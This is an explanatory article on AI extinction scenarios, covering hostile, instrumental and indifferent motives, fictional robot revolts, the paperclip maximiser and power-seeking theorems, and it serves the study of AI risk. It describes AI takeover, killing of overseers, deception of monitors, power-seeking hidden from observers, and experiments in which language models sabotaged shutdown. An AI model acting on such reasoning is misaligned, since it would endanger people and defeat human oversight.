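# AI extinction scenarios: the deliberate and the indifferent elimination of humanity, and the evidence for each

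## What an extinction scenario claims and what would count as evidence

An AI extinction scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could cause the death of every human being. Novelists and playwrights wrote the first ones, and philosophers, AI researchers and policy analysts have since added their own. Experts disagree sharply about whether any of them could come true. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, some researchers find extinction plausible. Others hold that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

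### The basic terms

Most recent scenarios start from the language model, a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce text of its own. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to reduce its errors on billions or trillions of examples. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, and penalises the rest. Developers cannot fully predict the model's behaviour, because it comes from this process and nobody writes it by hand.

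An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's controls, so that it can plan, act, look at the result and continue with little supervision. An agent can therefore act on the world directly, as well as through the people who read its answers, which is the only route open to a model that just answers questions.

An AI system is aligned when its aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend, and misaligned when they don't. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways misalignment happens. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human graders made AI systems better at convincing the graders but no more likely to be correct. Or the system may learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the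 coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Alignment and control are different. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people might keep control of a misaligned system if their safeguards were good enough, though researchers dispute whether any safeguards would be good enough for a very capable one. The extreme case is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Many extinction scenarios depend on superintelligence because the AI must be able to out-plan everyone who tries to stop it.

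### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Phrases like "the end of humanity" cover different outcomes, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In a collapse without recovery, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, possibly in comfort, but permanently lose any real influence over the future. The term "existential catastrophe" covers all three.

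The gap between a disaster and extinction is wider than it sounds. A plague that killed nine people in ten would leave roughly 800 million alive. People live on every continent and on remote islands, some of them depend little on electricity or trade, and survivors adapt. Whoever argues for extinction therefore needs a further mechanism that reaches the people whom the disaster missed. Sienicki and Sienicki put the point as an identity:

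P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that comes about through AI, and Q is the chance that humanity still avoids all three endpoints after C. The last term covers routes without a great disaster, such as a slow slide into disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but in an invented example where P(C) is 10% and Q is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. Evidence that raises P(C) is not by itself evidence about Q.

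Losing control of AI is also not the same as extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines the worst class of incident as one in which regaining control is impossible, and notes that even this would not always lead to extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives estimates that he calls low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, he guesses that about half of living people would die in expectation and that literal extinction is around 25% likely.

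### Why an AI would kill

An AI might be hostile and seek human death for its own sake. It might instead kill instrumentally, because people's deaths serve some other aim, such as getting rid of those who could switch it off. Or it might be indifferent and kill people as a side effect of its activity, as engineers drown animals when they flood a valley. Hostile and instrumental killing are both deliberate. "Aim" and "want" are shorthand here for the results that a system's behaviour steers towards. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that such steering requires neither consciousness nor feeling.

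In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish hostility from instrumental killing, which is killing as a means to some other goal. When something plans a killing and carries it out, they attribute it to hatred or ambition, so they see Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, as an enemy of mankind whatever its reason for attacking. Theorists tend to classify an AI by what it ultimately values. They would call an AI indifferent even if it deliberately wiped out humanity to protect its output of paperclips, because it would place no value on human life or human death.

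The AI's motive matters because it changes how much goodwill would be enough to save people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI-run industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. A very weak preference for human survival could then prevent deaths that are a side effect of the AI's activity. It would probably not prevent instrumental killing, where the deaths give the AI something it needs. He puts the chance of some such weak motivation at about 85%, whether it comes from the AI's own preferences or from bargains with other powers that care about humans. A reader who replied to the notes puts it at no more than 10 to 15%, partly because the reader thinks developers who had managed to instil real care for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too.

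Greenblatt also guesses how much each motive contributes to the chance of extinction after a takeover. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points, killing that helps to win or hold power for about 5, and an active wish to kill, the motive of the hostile machine in popular imagination, for about 4. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back. He thinks it unlikely that they would die passively and incidentally while factories spread, and expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, indifferent killing can become deliberate, because people who resist become an obstacle and the AI then has a reason to kill them that it lacked before.

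### Whose intent it is

In an AI extinction scenario, the AI need not be the one that intends to kill. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use a decision tree to sort scenarios, first by whether the deaths result from an intent to kill. If they do not, the omnicide (their word for the killing of all or almost all humans) is unintentional, as in their story of a machine economy that crowds people out. They then divide the intentional cases by who held the intent: a state, an institution, a few individuals or the AI itself.

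They write a story for each branch. In the first, states program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when a red line is crossed, and one reprisal triggers the next until the war is global. In the second, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. In the third, terrorists rehearse an attack on all of humanity inside a simulated world until the plan has no flaws left. In the last, two AI systems take over the internet, win a war with the help of human allies, build an economy that needs no people, and then harvest the biosphere, including humans, for materials.

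A scenario that fits several branches of the tree goes into the earliest one. The AI branch comes last, so it holds only cases in which no human intended the killing. Critch and Tsimerman also borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, which treats a murderer as having intended the deaths of bystanders too. The drone war therefore counts as intentional omnicide by states, though no government in the story wanted humanity to end.

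Harvesting humans for materials is hard to classify. Critch and Tsimerman classify it as AI intent, while Greenblatt lists something very similar, the dismantling of the biosphere for energy and material, as a by-product of industrial growth. A workable test is whether the AI's plan would still succeed if the people survived. Covering farmland with solar panels would, so the resulting deaths are a side effect. Killing the engineers who control the off switch is deliberate, because the plan fails if they live. Harvesting human bodies is also deliberate by this test, since the AI can't use people's bodies as raw material without killing them.

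Most of these stories also stop short of extinction in the strict sense. The drone war kills "almost all" humans, the pathogen kills "most", and the terrorists kill "most or all". Only the story of AI intent ends with the survivors being exterminated. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they consider only scenarios in which people are killed.

### The five links

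They wrote because people in policy debates constantly ask them, "But how?" The question is fair, and AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, which catalogues arguments on both sides, lists the scarcity of concrete and realistic scenarios among the general reasons for doubt.

Sienicki and Sienicki use what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach. They break a scenario into transitions and ask, for each one, what should have stopped it and why that barrier would fail. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the opportunity. With the later stages that Sienicki and Sienicki add, a full extinction scenario has five links.

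1. **Capability.** One AI system, or many together, can do what the story requires, for instance plan over long periods or deceive its overseers.
2. **A harmful aim or effect.** The system's behaviour tends towards people's deaths, through any of the motives above or because a human directs it that way.
3. **Access to means.** The system can reach something that kills on a vast scale. This need not involve an escape, since operators may grant wide permissions for convenience.
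4. **Failure of the human response.** Tests miss the danger, or managers overrule them. Nobody shuts the system down in time, perhaps because essential services have come to depend on it.
5. **No survivors.** The harm reaches everyone, including people far from any city, and nothing that remains can keep a population going.

The order of the steps is not fixed, and some scenarios skip a step or take several at once. A single barrier can still stop the sequence. For example, a badly misaligned system with narrow permissions may do little damage. But barriers that look separate can share a weakness, as when the monitoring team and the emergency services rely on the same communications network.

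Much of the disagreement about extinction is about how strongly the links depend on one another. If each link has an even chance and the links are independent, the whole chain has a probability of about 3%. Someone who expects superintelligence will reject the assumption of independence. On that view, an AI able to out-think all of humanity would find its own access, defeat the human response and hunt down the survivors, so the probability of extinction depends almost entirely on the first two links. A sceptic sees the links as separate steps, each with its own physical and institutional obstacles. The chain itself does not establish either position, and there is less evidence about how strongly the links depend on each other than about any single link.

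### What kind of evidence reaches which link

Nobody can run extinction as an experiment, so all the evidence is indirect, and each kind of it reaches only part of the chain.

Formal arguments are relevant mainly to the harmful aim. The best-known result is a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about idealised learning agents. Under certain symmetry conditions, most of the reward functions one could give such an agent make it optimal to keep its options open, which often means gaining control over what happens next. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this describes optimal policies, and that a real system may never learn the optimal one. The theorem also does not address whether the agent would succeed.

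Experiments test capability and, less often, propensity, which is whether a system would use a dangerous ability. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication on whether the test measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence and not an estimate of probability. No study did well on carrying over to real use. For the most dangerous abilities perhaps none ever will, because a responsible researcher cannot release a model to see whether it spreads. The systems in these studies date from mid-2025 at the latest, and Uuk and colleagues add that their verdict does not refute the theoretical arguments, since the predicted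 behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. That is true, but experiments that could not have counted against the theory also give it little support.

The objection that test settings are artificial does not apply to incidents outside the laboratory. Such an incident can show capability, harmful behaviour and access occurring together, as well as how long people took to notice and whether they could stop it. It provides much less evidence about survivors because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, recovery from a local incident does not reveal the odds of recovering from a global one. They would rather have researchers measure narrower quantities, such as the chance that overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and the chance that they can then stop it. Both bear directly on the human response and can be measured now.

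In a feasibility study, the analyst assumes that the AI has the capability the scenario claims and aims to kill everyone, then examines whether any physical means could reach everyone. This is the only kind of evidence that directly addresses the last link. Research on cascading failures in power, communications and transport explains how a disruption spreads, but not whether anyone would survive it.

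Expert judgement has the appeal of covering the whole chain at once. In a large survey by AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was framed. AI Impacts counters that none of the underlying reasoning is rigorous and that estimates for so rare an event should start very low. A single figure also hides the reasoning behind it. One expert may say 10% because she thinks a takeover is likely but would probably leave survivors, and another because he thinks a takeover is unlikely but would certainly kill everyone. Proof that no pathogen could reach every island should lower the second expert's estimate far more than the first's.

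## The robot revolt, from R.U.R. to The Terminator

In a robot revolt story, machines deliberately kill the people who made them. This is the most familiar form of deliberate elimination, but many writers who take AI extinction seriously distance themselves from it. The main versions differ a good deal in why the machines kill, and the usual objection to the story applies to some versions much better than others.

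### Butler: machines take over and nobody dies

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. He applied the theory to machines, suggesting that usefulness to people plays the role among them that natural selection plays among plants and animals. He wrote that machines would eventually become the superior race, and that humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans.

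Butler's machines have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice", and they treat people kindly because they need people to build, feed and repair them. Humans are permanently disempowered but comfortable. Only the letter-writer calls for killing, in an immediate "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that if this is no longer possible, human servitude has already begun.

In this picture, people are safe only as long as the machines depend on them. Butler says the dependence will last until machines can reproduce on their own, and he points out that machinery already helps to make machinery. He later worked the idea into a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), which the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited in 1951 when he said that machines would at some stage take control.

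### R.U.R.: a workers' revolt

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* opened in Prague early in 1921 and came out in English in 1923. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory on a remote island makes robots from artificial living matter rather than metal and sells them as workers for $150 each. They are highly intelligent and, according to the manager, have no soul.

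In *R.U.R.*, people teach the robots to kill before the robots revolt. Workers in America smash the robots that have replaced them, and people arm the robots against the workers. Governments then use robots as soldiers, and one robot army kills more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on its commander's orders. When the robots organise, they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They seize the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships, and issue a manifesto ordering robots everywhere to kill every man and woman, preserve the factories and mines, and go back to work.

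Their leader, Radius, resents taking orders from people who are weaker and less skilled than he is. He wants to have no master and to be master over people. After the massacre he gives another reason: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." Seton Hill University's *RUR*, a guide to the play, notes that the English translator merged two robot characters into one and toned down the ending, so Radius's motives in English may not be exactly those Čapek gave him. The plot is still plainly a revolt of labour against its owners. The robots spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do.

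The characters disagree about the cause of the revolt. Dr. Gall, the factory's physiologist, blames himself because he secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable. He did it for Helena, the manager's wife, who hoped that robots would not hate people if they were a little more human. The business manager replies that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the number of robots and the customers who kept ordering more. Humanity is already dying out when the revolt begins, because people have become superfluous and births have stopped. Universities petition for limits on robot production, while shareholders, armies and manufacturers press for more. Critics concentrated on the robots, but Čapek answered that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

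R.U.R. is also unusual in following the killing through to the last survivor. A year later, the robots send ships and expeditions all over the world to look for living people, because they can't make more robots themselves, but they find no one. Helena burned both copies of the formula on the morning of the attack, and within twenty years no robot will be left. Butler thought machines would look after the people they depended on, but Čapek's robots, who depend on people just as heavily, discover this only after killing them.

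### Hatred and self-defence in the Cold War

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) moves the revolt into the Cold War. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a military supercomputer to fight the Third World War. The three merge into a single mind, AM, which turns the war's strategies on all of humanity. The narrator explains, in a passage quoted in LitCharts' study guide *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, that people gave AM sentience by accident and left it trapped, able to think but with nothing to do with its thoughts. It killed out of rage and "the innate loathing that all machines had always held" for their makers. AM describes its hatred to its victims in a speech quoted at the start of Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*. It imagines the word "hate" engraved on every tiny stretch of its 387.44 million miles of circuits,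 and says this would not equal one billionth of the hate it feels.

AM nonetheless keeps five people alive to torture them. An AI that kills out of pure hatred has a reason to stop just short of extinction, because it wants someone left to suffer. This makes AM's motive the most frightening of the four, but also an odd explanation for extinction, the outcome people usually associate with it.

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, the network that runs American defence, tries to exterminate humanity. A soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and immediately decided to kill them. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked after its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. It fired missiles at Russia so that the counterstrike would kill its enemies at home. Skynet kills to keep itself running, so its killing is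 instrumental and doesn't require hatred. It uses weapons that two hostile states had already pointed at each other, but fails to kill everyone. The survivors organise and fight back, so Skynet sends a robot assassin back from 2029 to find their leader's mother.

### The case against hostility

By the 2010s, writers on AI risk were careful to distance themselves from these plots. Eden (2016) wrote *The Singularity Controversy* for the Sapience Project, a London think tank that had spent years studying the "singularity", a supposed point at which superintelligence emerges and human affairs become unpredictable. He had also co-edited a volume of essays in which critics rebutted each contribution. He complained that opponents kept attacking the plots of films, and that some had attributed those plots to writers who rejected them. Nearly all the careful accounts he knew dismissed the robot uprising,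 and he concluded that the danger comes from indifference rather than malevolence.

Eden argues, in part, that people anthropomorphize artificial minds, reading into them human qualities they lack. People expect such a mind to develop emotions such as malice and needs such as autonomy, but he says nobody explains how these would arise in a machine, so they would have to appear from nothing. He thinks Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more than necessary, lets us safely ignore the possibility.

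He also argues that an AI could do enormous harm without malice. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon. They hunted the sea mink to extinction without meaning to, and they destroy anthills to build motorways. Eden suggests that the wider the gap in intelligence, the less the stronger party may care about the weaker. He thinks the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets off forces he can't control, is a better fable for AI than *The Terminator*.

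Harm does not require malice, but only the ants die through indifference in the strict sense. Hunters deliberately killed sea mink for their fur, and people deliberately kill pigs for meat. Eden leaves out this kind of instrumental killing when he contrasts malevolence with indifference. He comes close to it when he mentions AI theorist Stephen Omohundro's argument that self-preservation may be a basic drive of some advanced systems, though he adds that the argument rests on several assumptions. Skynet acts on such a drive in the sequel. Even if the case against malice succeeds completely, then, it does not rule out deliberate elimination.

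The claim that human traits would have to come from nowhere has become less plausible. Eden was thinking of systems whose programmers design the goals, and his main example is a well-meaning team that makes a design mistake. It is reasonable to expect no resentment in such a system if nobody writes it in. But a language model learns from human writing, which is full of resentment, revenge and contempt, and includes stories about robots that hate their makers. To continue a furious letter well, a model must have picked up a good deal about how furious people think and write. It can therefore learn human traits, or working imitations of them, from its training text, and models have voiced hostility in tests. Occam's razor now gives little reason to assume that such traits will be absent.

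This doesn't show that a robot revolt is likely. A model that can write convincing lines for Radius need not share his aims, and developers then train it towards answers that people prefer, which rarely favour killing. Human writing also contains pity, loyalty and affection. If training on it can pass on hostility, it can presumably pass on some concern for people too. Such inheritance from human writing would count against pure indifference as much as against Eden's dismissal of malice. It is harder to tell whether a hostile pattern, once present, would persist from one situation to the next and steer what an agent does with its tools. Experiments might settle that, but reasoning about what machines are like in general can't.

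The charge of anthropomorphism is strongest against Ellison, whose machines hate people innately and for no reason the narrator can give, and much weaker against Čapek. Radius has a better brain than other robots because Gall gave him one, and he works in the library because Helena wanted him to read everything. When she explains that she hoped robots that were more human would hate people less, her husband answers, "Nobody can hate man more than man." Learning domination from the human record is much closer to how language models acquire their habits than anything in Eden's report.

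### Whether the films change opinion

People who think the fear of killer robots is overblown often blame films. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wondering whether anyone would fear such machines if science fiction had not prepared them to.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the idea in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarise in Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in a question changed the answers. Neither the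 order nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so when the film questions came first.

The label result matches Carpenter's earlier survey, in which support for a campaign to ban the weapons was the same whether or not she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had.

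This is decent evidence against the idea that a scary phrase or a passing reminder of a film drives public opinion. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the films themselves. Young and Carpenter could vary the order and wording of their questions, but not how much science fiction people had already watched, so whatever makes someone a fan may also make that person wary of armed machines. Surveys by Brewer and colleagues (2022) and Nader and colleagues (2022) found that science fiction viewing also predicts attitudes towards AI, but these correlations don't establish the cause either. There is also little of a comparison group, because few American adults can have avoided all exposure to the Terminator.

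The experiment also measured opinions about weapons, which someone can oppose without expecting a machine to wipe out humanity. When Young and Carpenter let people explain their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons against letting a machine decide whom to kill.

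## The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a superintelligence that destroys humanity while pursuing a trivial goal. It became the standard example of the indifferent AI that Eden and others contrast with the rebellious robot.

### Bostrom's version and Yudkowsky's

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, with no desire to free itself, or it might want only to make as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. He later suggests that the paperclip goal could arise if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The AI would then start turning first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

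Bostrom doesn't mention anyone's death in the story, and the reader has to infer it from what happens to the earth. He still concluded that people would probably be safest if they built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a different failure. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about AI and rationality, credits him with first mentioning the idea, on a mailing list. In his version, people give the AI some goal other than making paperclips, but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to any human, such as filling the universe with tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips.

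In Bostrom's version, better programmers might have prevented the disaster by specifying the right goal, but in Yudkowsky's they might specify it perfectly and still get an AI that makes squiggles. The agent that learned to run to the coin's old position instead of to the coin is a small, harmless example of this second failure. Bostrom's version is better known, but Yudkowsky's is closer to how developers now make AI, since nobody writes a language model's goals by hand.

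The example illustrates two ideas, that a very capable mind need not share any human values and that a goal can look harmless and still be dangerous. Neither version predicts that someone will build a paperclip AI. According to LessWrong, paperclips suited the purpose because such a machine is very unlikely and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example does predict that people would die if a superintelligence had a goal like this, and that claim needs an argument.

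### The argument step by step

The argument starts with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to an end. A route planner is equally good at finding the quickest way to a hospital and the quickest way out of town after a robbery. On Bostrom's account, a superintelligence would have far greater skill, which could likewise serve almost any goal.

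Bostrom argues that an intelligent AI could still pursue paperclips, though many people feel that it would notice they are pointless. He cites David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so an AI could know every fact about human welfare and not care. His argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

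The thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom also claims that an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Experience with language models so far suggests the opposite. Developers get a fair imitation of human concerns by training on human writing, but nobody knows how to make such a model care about only one thing.

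Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals favour the same means. Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have a number of "basic drives", including self-preservation, unless designers counteracted them. Bostrom keeps the idea but dislikes the word "drive". He notes that almost everyone in a modern society has a reason to fill in a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it.

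A paperclip maximiser has a reason to stay in operation, because it makes no paperclips once it is off. It has a reason to protect its goal, because a later version of itself with another goal would make fewer. Better reasoning, better technology and more matter and energy would all increase output. The same reasons apply to an AI that calculates digits of pi. Bostrom allows for exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, and an agent surrounded by equally strong rivals may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources.

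It is less obvious why the machine never has enough. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines its goal as a sum over all the paperclips that ever exist:

U = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

where each T is the number of seconds that one paperclip lasts. The billionth paperclip adds as much as the first, so no pile is big enough. Bostrom doubts that a modest target would help. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on gathering resources to check that there really were 32, and then check again, because each check makes success slightly more certain. This works only if the checking costs the AI nothing it cares about. A small penalty for using resources, or a willingness to stop when it was sure enough, would end it.

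The last step in the argument links the AI's pursuit of resources to human death. Bostrom observes that people are certainly a physical resource and possibly a threat, but he doesn't claim that such an AI would kill them in every situation. It might cooperate for as long as cooperation served its goal, then change its behaviour abruptly once it expected more paperclips, or more digits of pi, from a world without humans.

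Only part of this scenario is indifferent elimination. Starvation after factories cover the farmland would be a side effect, but killing people as a threat or for their material would be deliberate. Those killings would be instrumental, since the maximiser has no malice. Yudkowsky's slogan for the whole idea, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else", describes the killing for material. The maximiser by definition has no regard for people, so whether an AI with slight regard for them would spare them is a separate dispute.

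### Counting the ways to stay on

The reasoning about shutdown has a mathematical version, a theorem about idealised learning agents. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved it, and a conference published the paper in 2021.

An agent has one decision to make. It can let its operators switch it off, which leads to a single end state. Or it can stay on and then choose among three outcomes. Nobody knows what the agent values, so let chance give each of the four end states a value, drawing all four independently from the same range. Each is then equally likely to come out highest. Being off is the best result one time in four, and staying on is best the other three times. If an agent that stays on can choose among n outcomes, the chance that staying on is best is

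n / (n + 1)

which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine. Nothing in this assumes that the agent fears death.

Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking the best result the agent could reach from its current state under each of many possible goals, then averaging those results. If each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can pick the best of three outcomes gets 3/4.

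The theorem doesn't require a random draw. Any four different values, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and being off receives the highest value in only six of them. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that collect rewards as they move through a finite set of states, given some conditions on which states each action leads to. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

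They apply a version of this to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its score. A player caught by the ghosts is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of lasting patterns of play. Staying alive is therefore the best long-run strategy under most ways of scoring the game.

From this they conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense, but they say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking agents disempower others. The proof also assumes that the agent has a full view of its surroundings.

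Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) shows how much the result depends on what counts as a state. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in the example above, and staying out leads to three possible outcomes, entering Dreamland is best 10 times in 13. If agents really would enter it, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a clever agent would see that these states are much the same, the number of states doesn't determine its choice, and the original count doesn't predict its behaviour either.

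The second possibility is far more plausible. A defender of the theorem can then say that the outcomes an agent can reach while it is running differ in ways that matter to many goals, as a world full of factories differs from a world without them. That seems right, but it is a claim about what agents are likely to value, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such claim.

Training is also unlike a lottery, because developers select for some values over others. Thorstad gives an analogy in which he can help an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. A rearrangement that swaps the two numbers would make him prefer robbing her. His upbringing pushed him towards the first set of values and away from the second, so the possibility of the swap doesn't show that he was lucky to avoid it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list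 creates many more wicked rearrangements but doesn't make him more likely to have any of them.

Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that a reward which doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a stronger reply, that training rewards useful results and seeking power often produces them. If trainers penalise the cases they notice, they may end up rewarding power-seeking that is discreet or that happens where nobody is watching. Training would then be biased towards or against power-seeking, rather than selecting goals at random, depending on the tasks and on how closely people watch. Experiments can investigate this bias, which is beyond the scope of the theorem.

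### From useful to lethal

Even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that an AI would seize it, or that people would die if it did. Thorstad thinks the usual argument conflates the claims that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents are likely to pursue power, and that many are likely to pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

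This objection does not apply to the paperclip maximiser itself, which cares only about paperclips. It applies when someone extends a conclusion about the maximiser to a system with many concerns, and Thorstad thinks language models are such systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer quickly, gives every living person tumours to run trials faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would consider doing this in the same position. It said no and gave the right moral reasons.

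This is weak evidence, because models learn which answers people approve of. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can deny a motive to preserve themselves while acting on it, and proposes a better test. A model considers the same decision twice, once as the deployed system that may be replaced and once as the candidate replacement. If it recommends keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second, its advice depends on whose survival is at stake, whatever it says about its motives.

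An agent that wants to keep its options open also won't necessarily get rid of people. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But Gallow points out that disempowering humans could close options as well as open them, since it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that prefers to keep its options also need not take extreme measures to secure them.

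In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea. He drops the special assumptions about rewards and models an agent with unknown goals moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. In this setting, he shows that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power. For example, whether money or influence is more useful to an AI depends on its goal. The ranking is more informative when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can serve almost any goal.

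The theory is most informative about an AI that is already close to being able to take over, like the one in the paperclip story, and much less informative about the weaker systems that would have to come first. It also doesn't settle what happens to people. Tarsney mentions both wiping humanity out and enslaving it as ways to secure power. The conclusion that the AI would kill people needs an extra premise, either that killing them is the easiest way to remove a threat or that the AI's final goal uses up what they need to live. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because he finds it unclear whether alignment will be hard.

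### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument relies on two incompatible notions of intelligence. To defeat humanity, an AI would need general intelligence of the human sort, which lets people ask whether their goals are worth having. Orthogonality is plausible for a narrower skill, finding the means to a given end. A machine with only that skill might not be able to outwit everyone, while a generally intelligent machine might reconsider making paperclips.

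In a 2003 paper, Bostrom defined superintelligence to include general wisdom and social skills, and added that such an AI could easily surpass people in moral thinking. By his 2012 paper, he had narrowed intelligence to skill at reasoning about means and ends.

A defender can answer that being good at moral reasoning differs from being moved by it. An agent that reviews its goals must also judge them by some standard, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will approve of the goal it already has. Bostrom used the same reasoning in 2003 to reassure readers that an AI that truly cared about people would not turn itself into one that didn't. But he limited the point to minds with a single, clearly identified top goal, and said that humans may not have one. The objection is therefore weak against the maximiser as defined, but stronger against the assumption that a real superintelligence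 would have a single top goal that everything else serves.

### What language models do

Experiments since 2025 have tested whether language models pursue instrumental goals. In some tests, models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes this behaviour to instrumental convergence, arguing that it results from combining a goal with tools and awareness of the situation, and involves no survival instinct. The evidence for this is less clear, because follow-up work on one well-known set-up, in which models solved simple maths problems, traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions.

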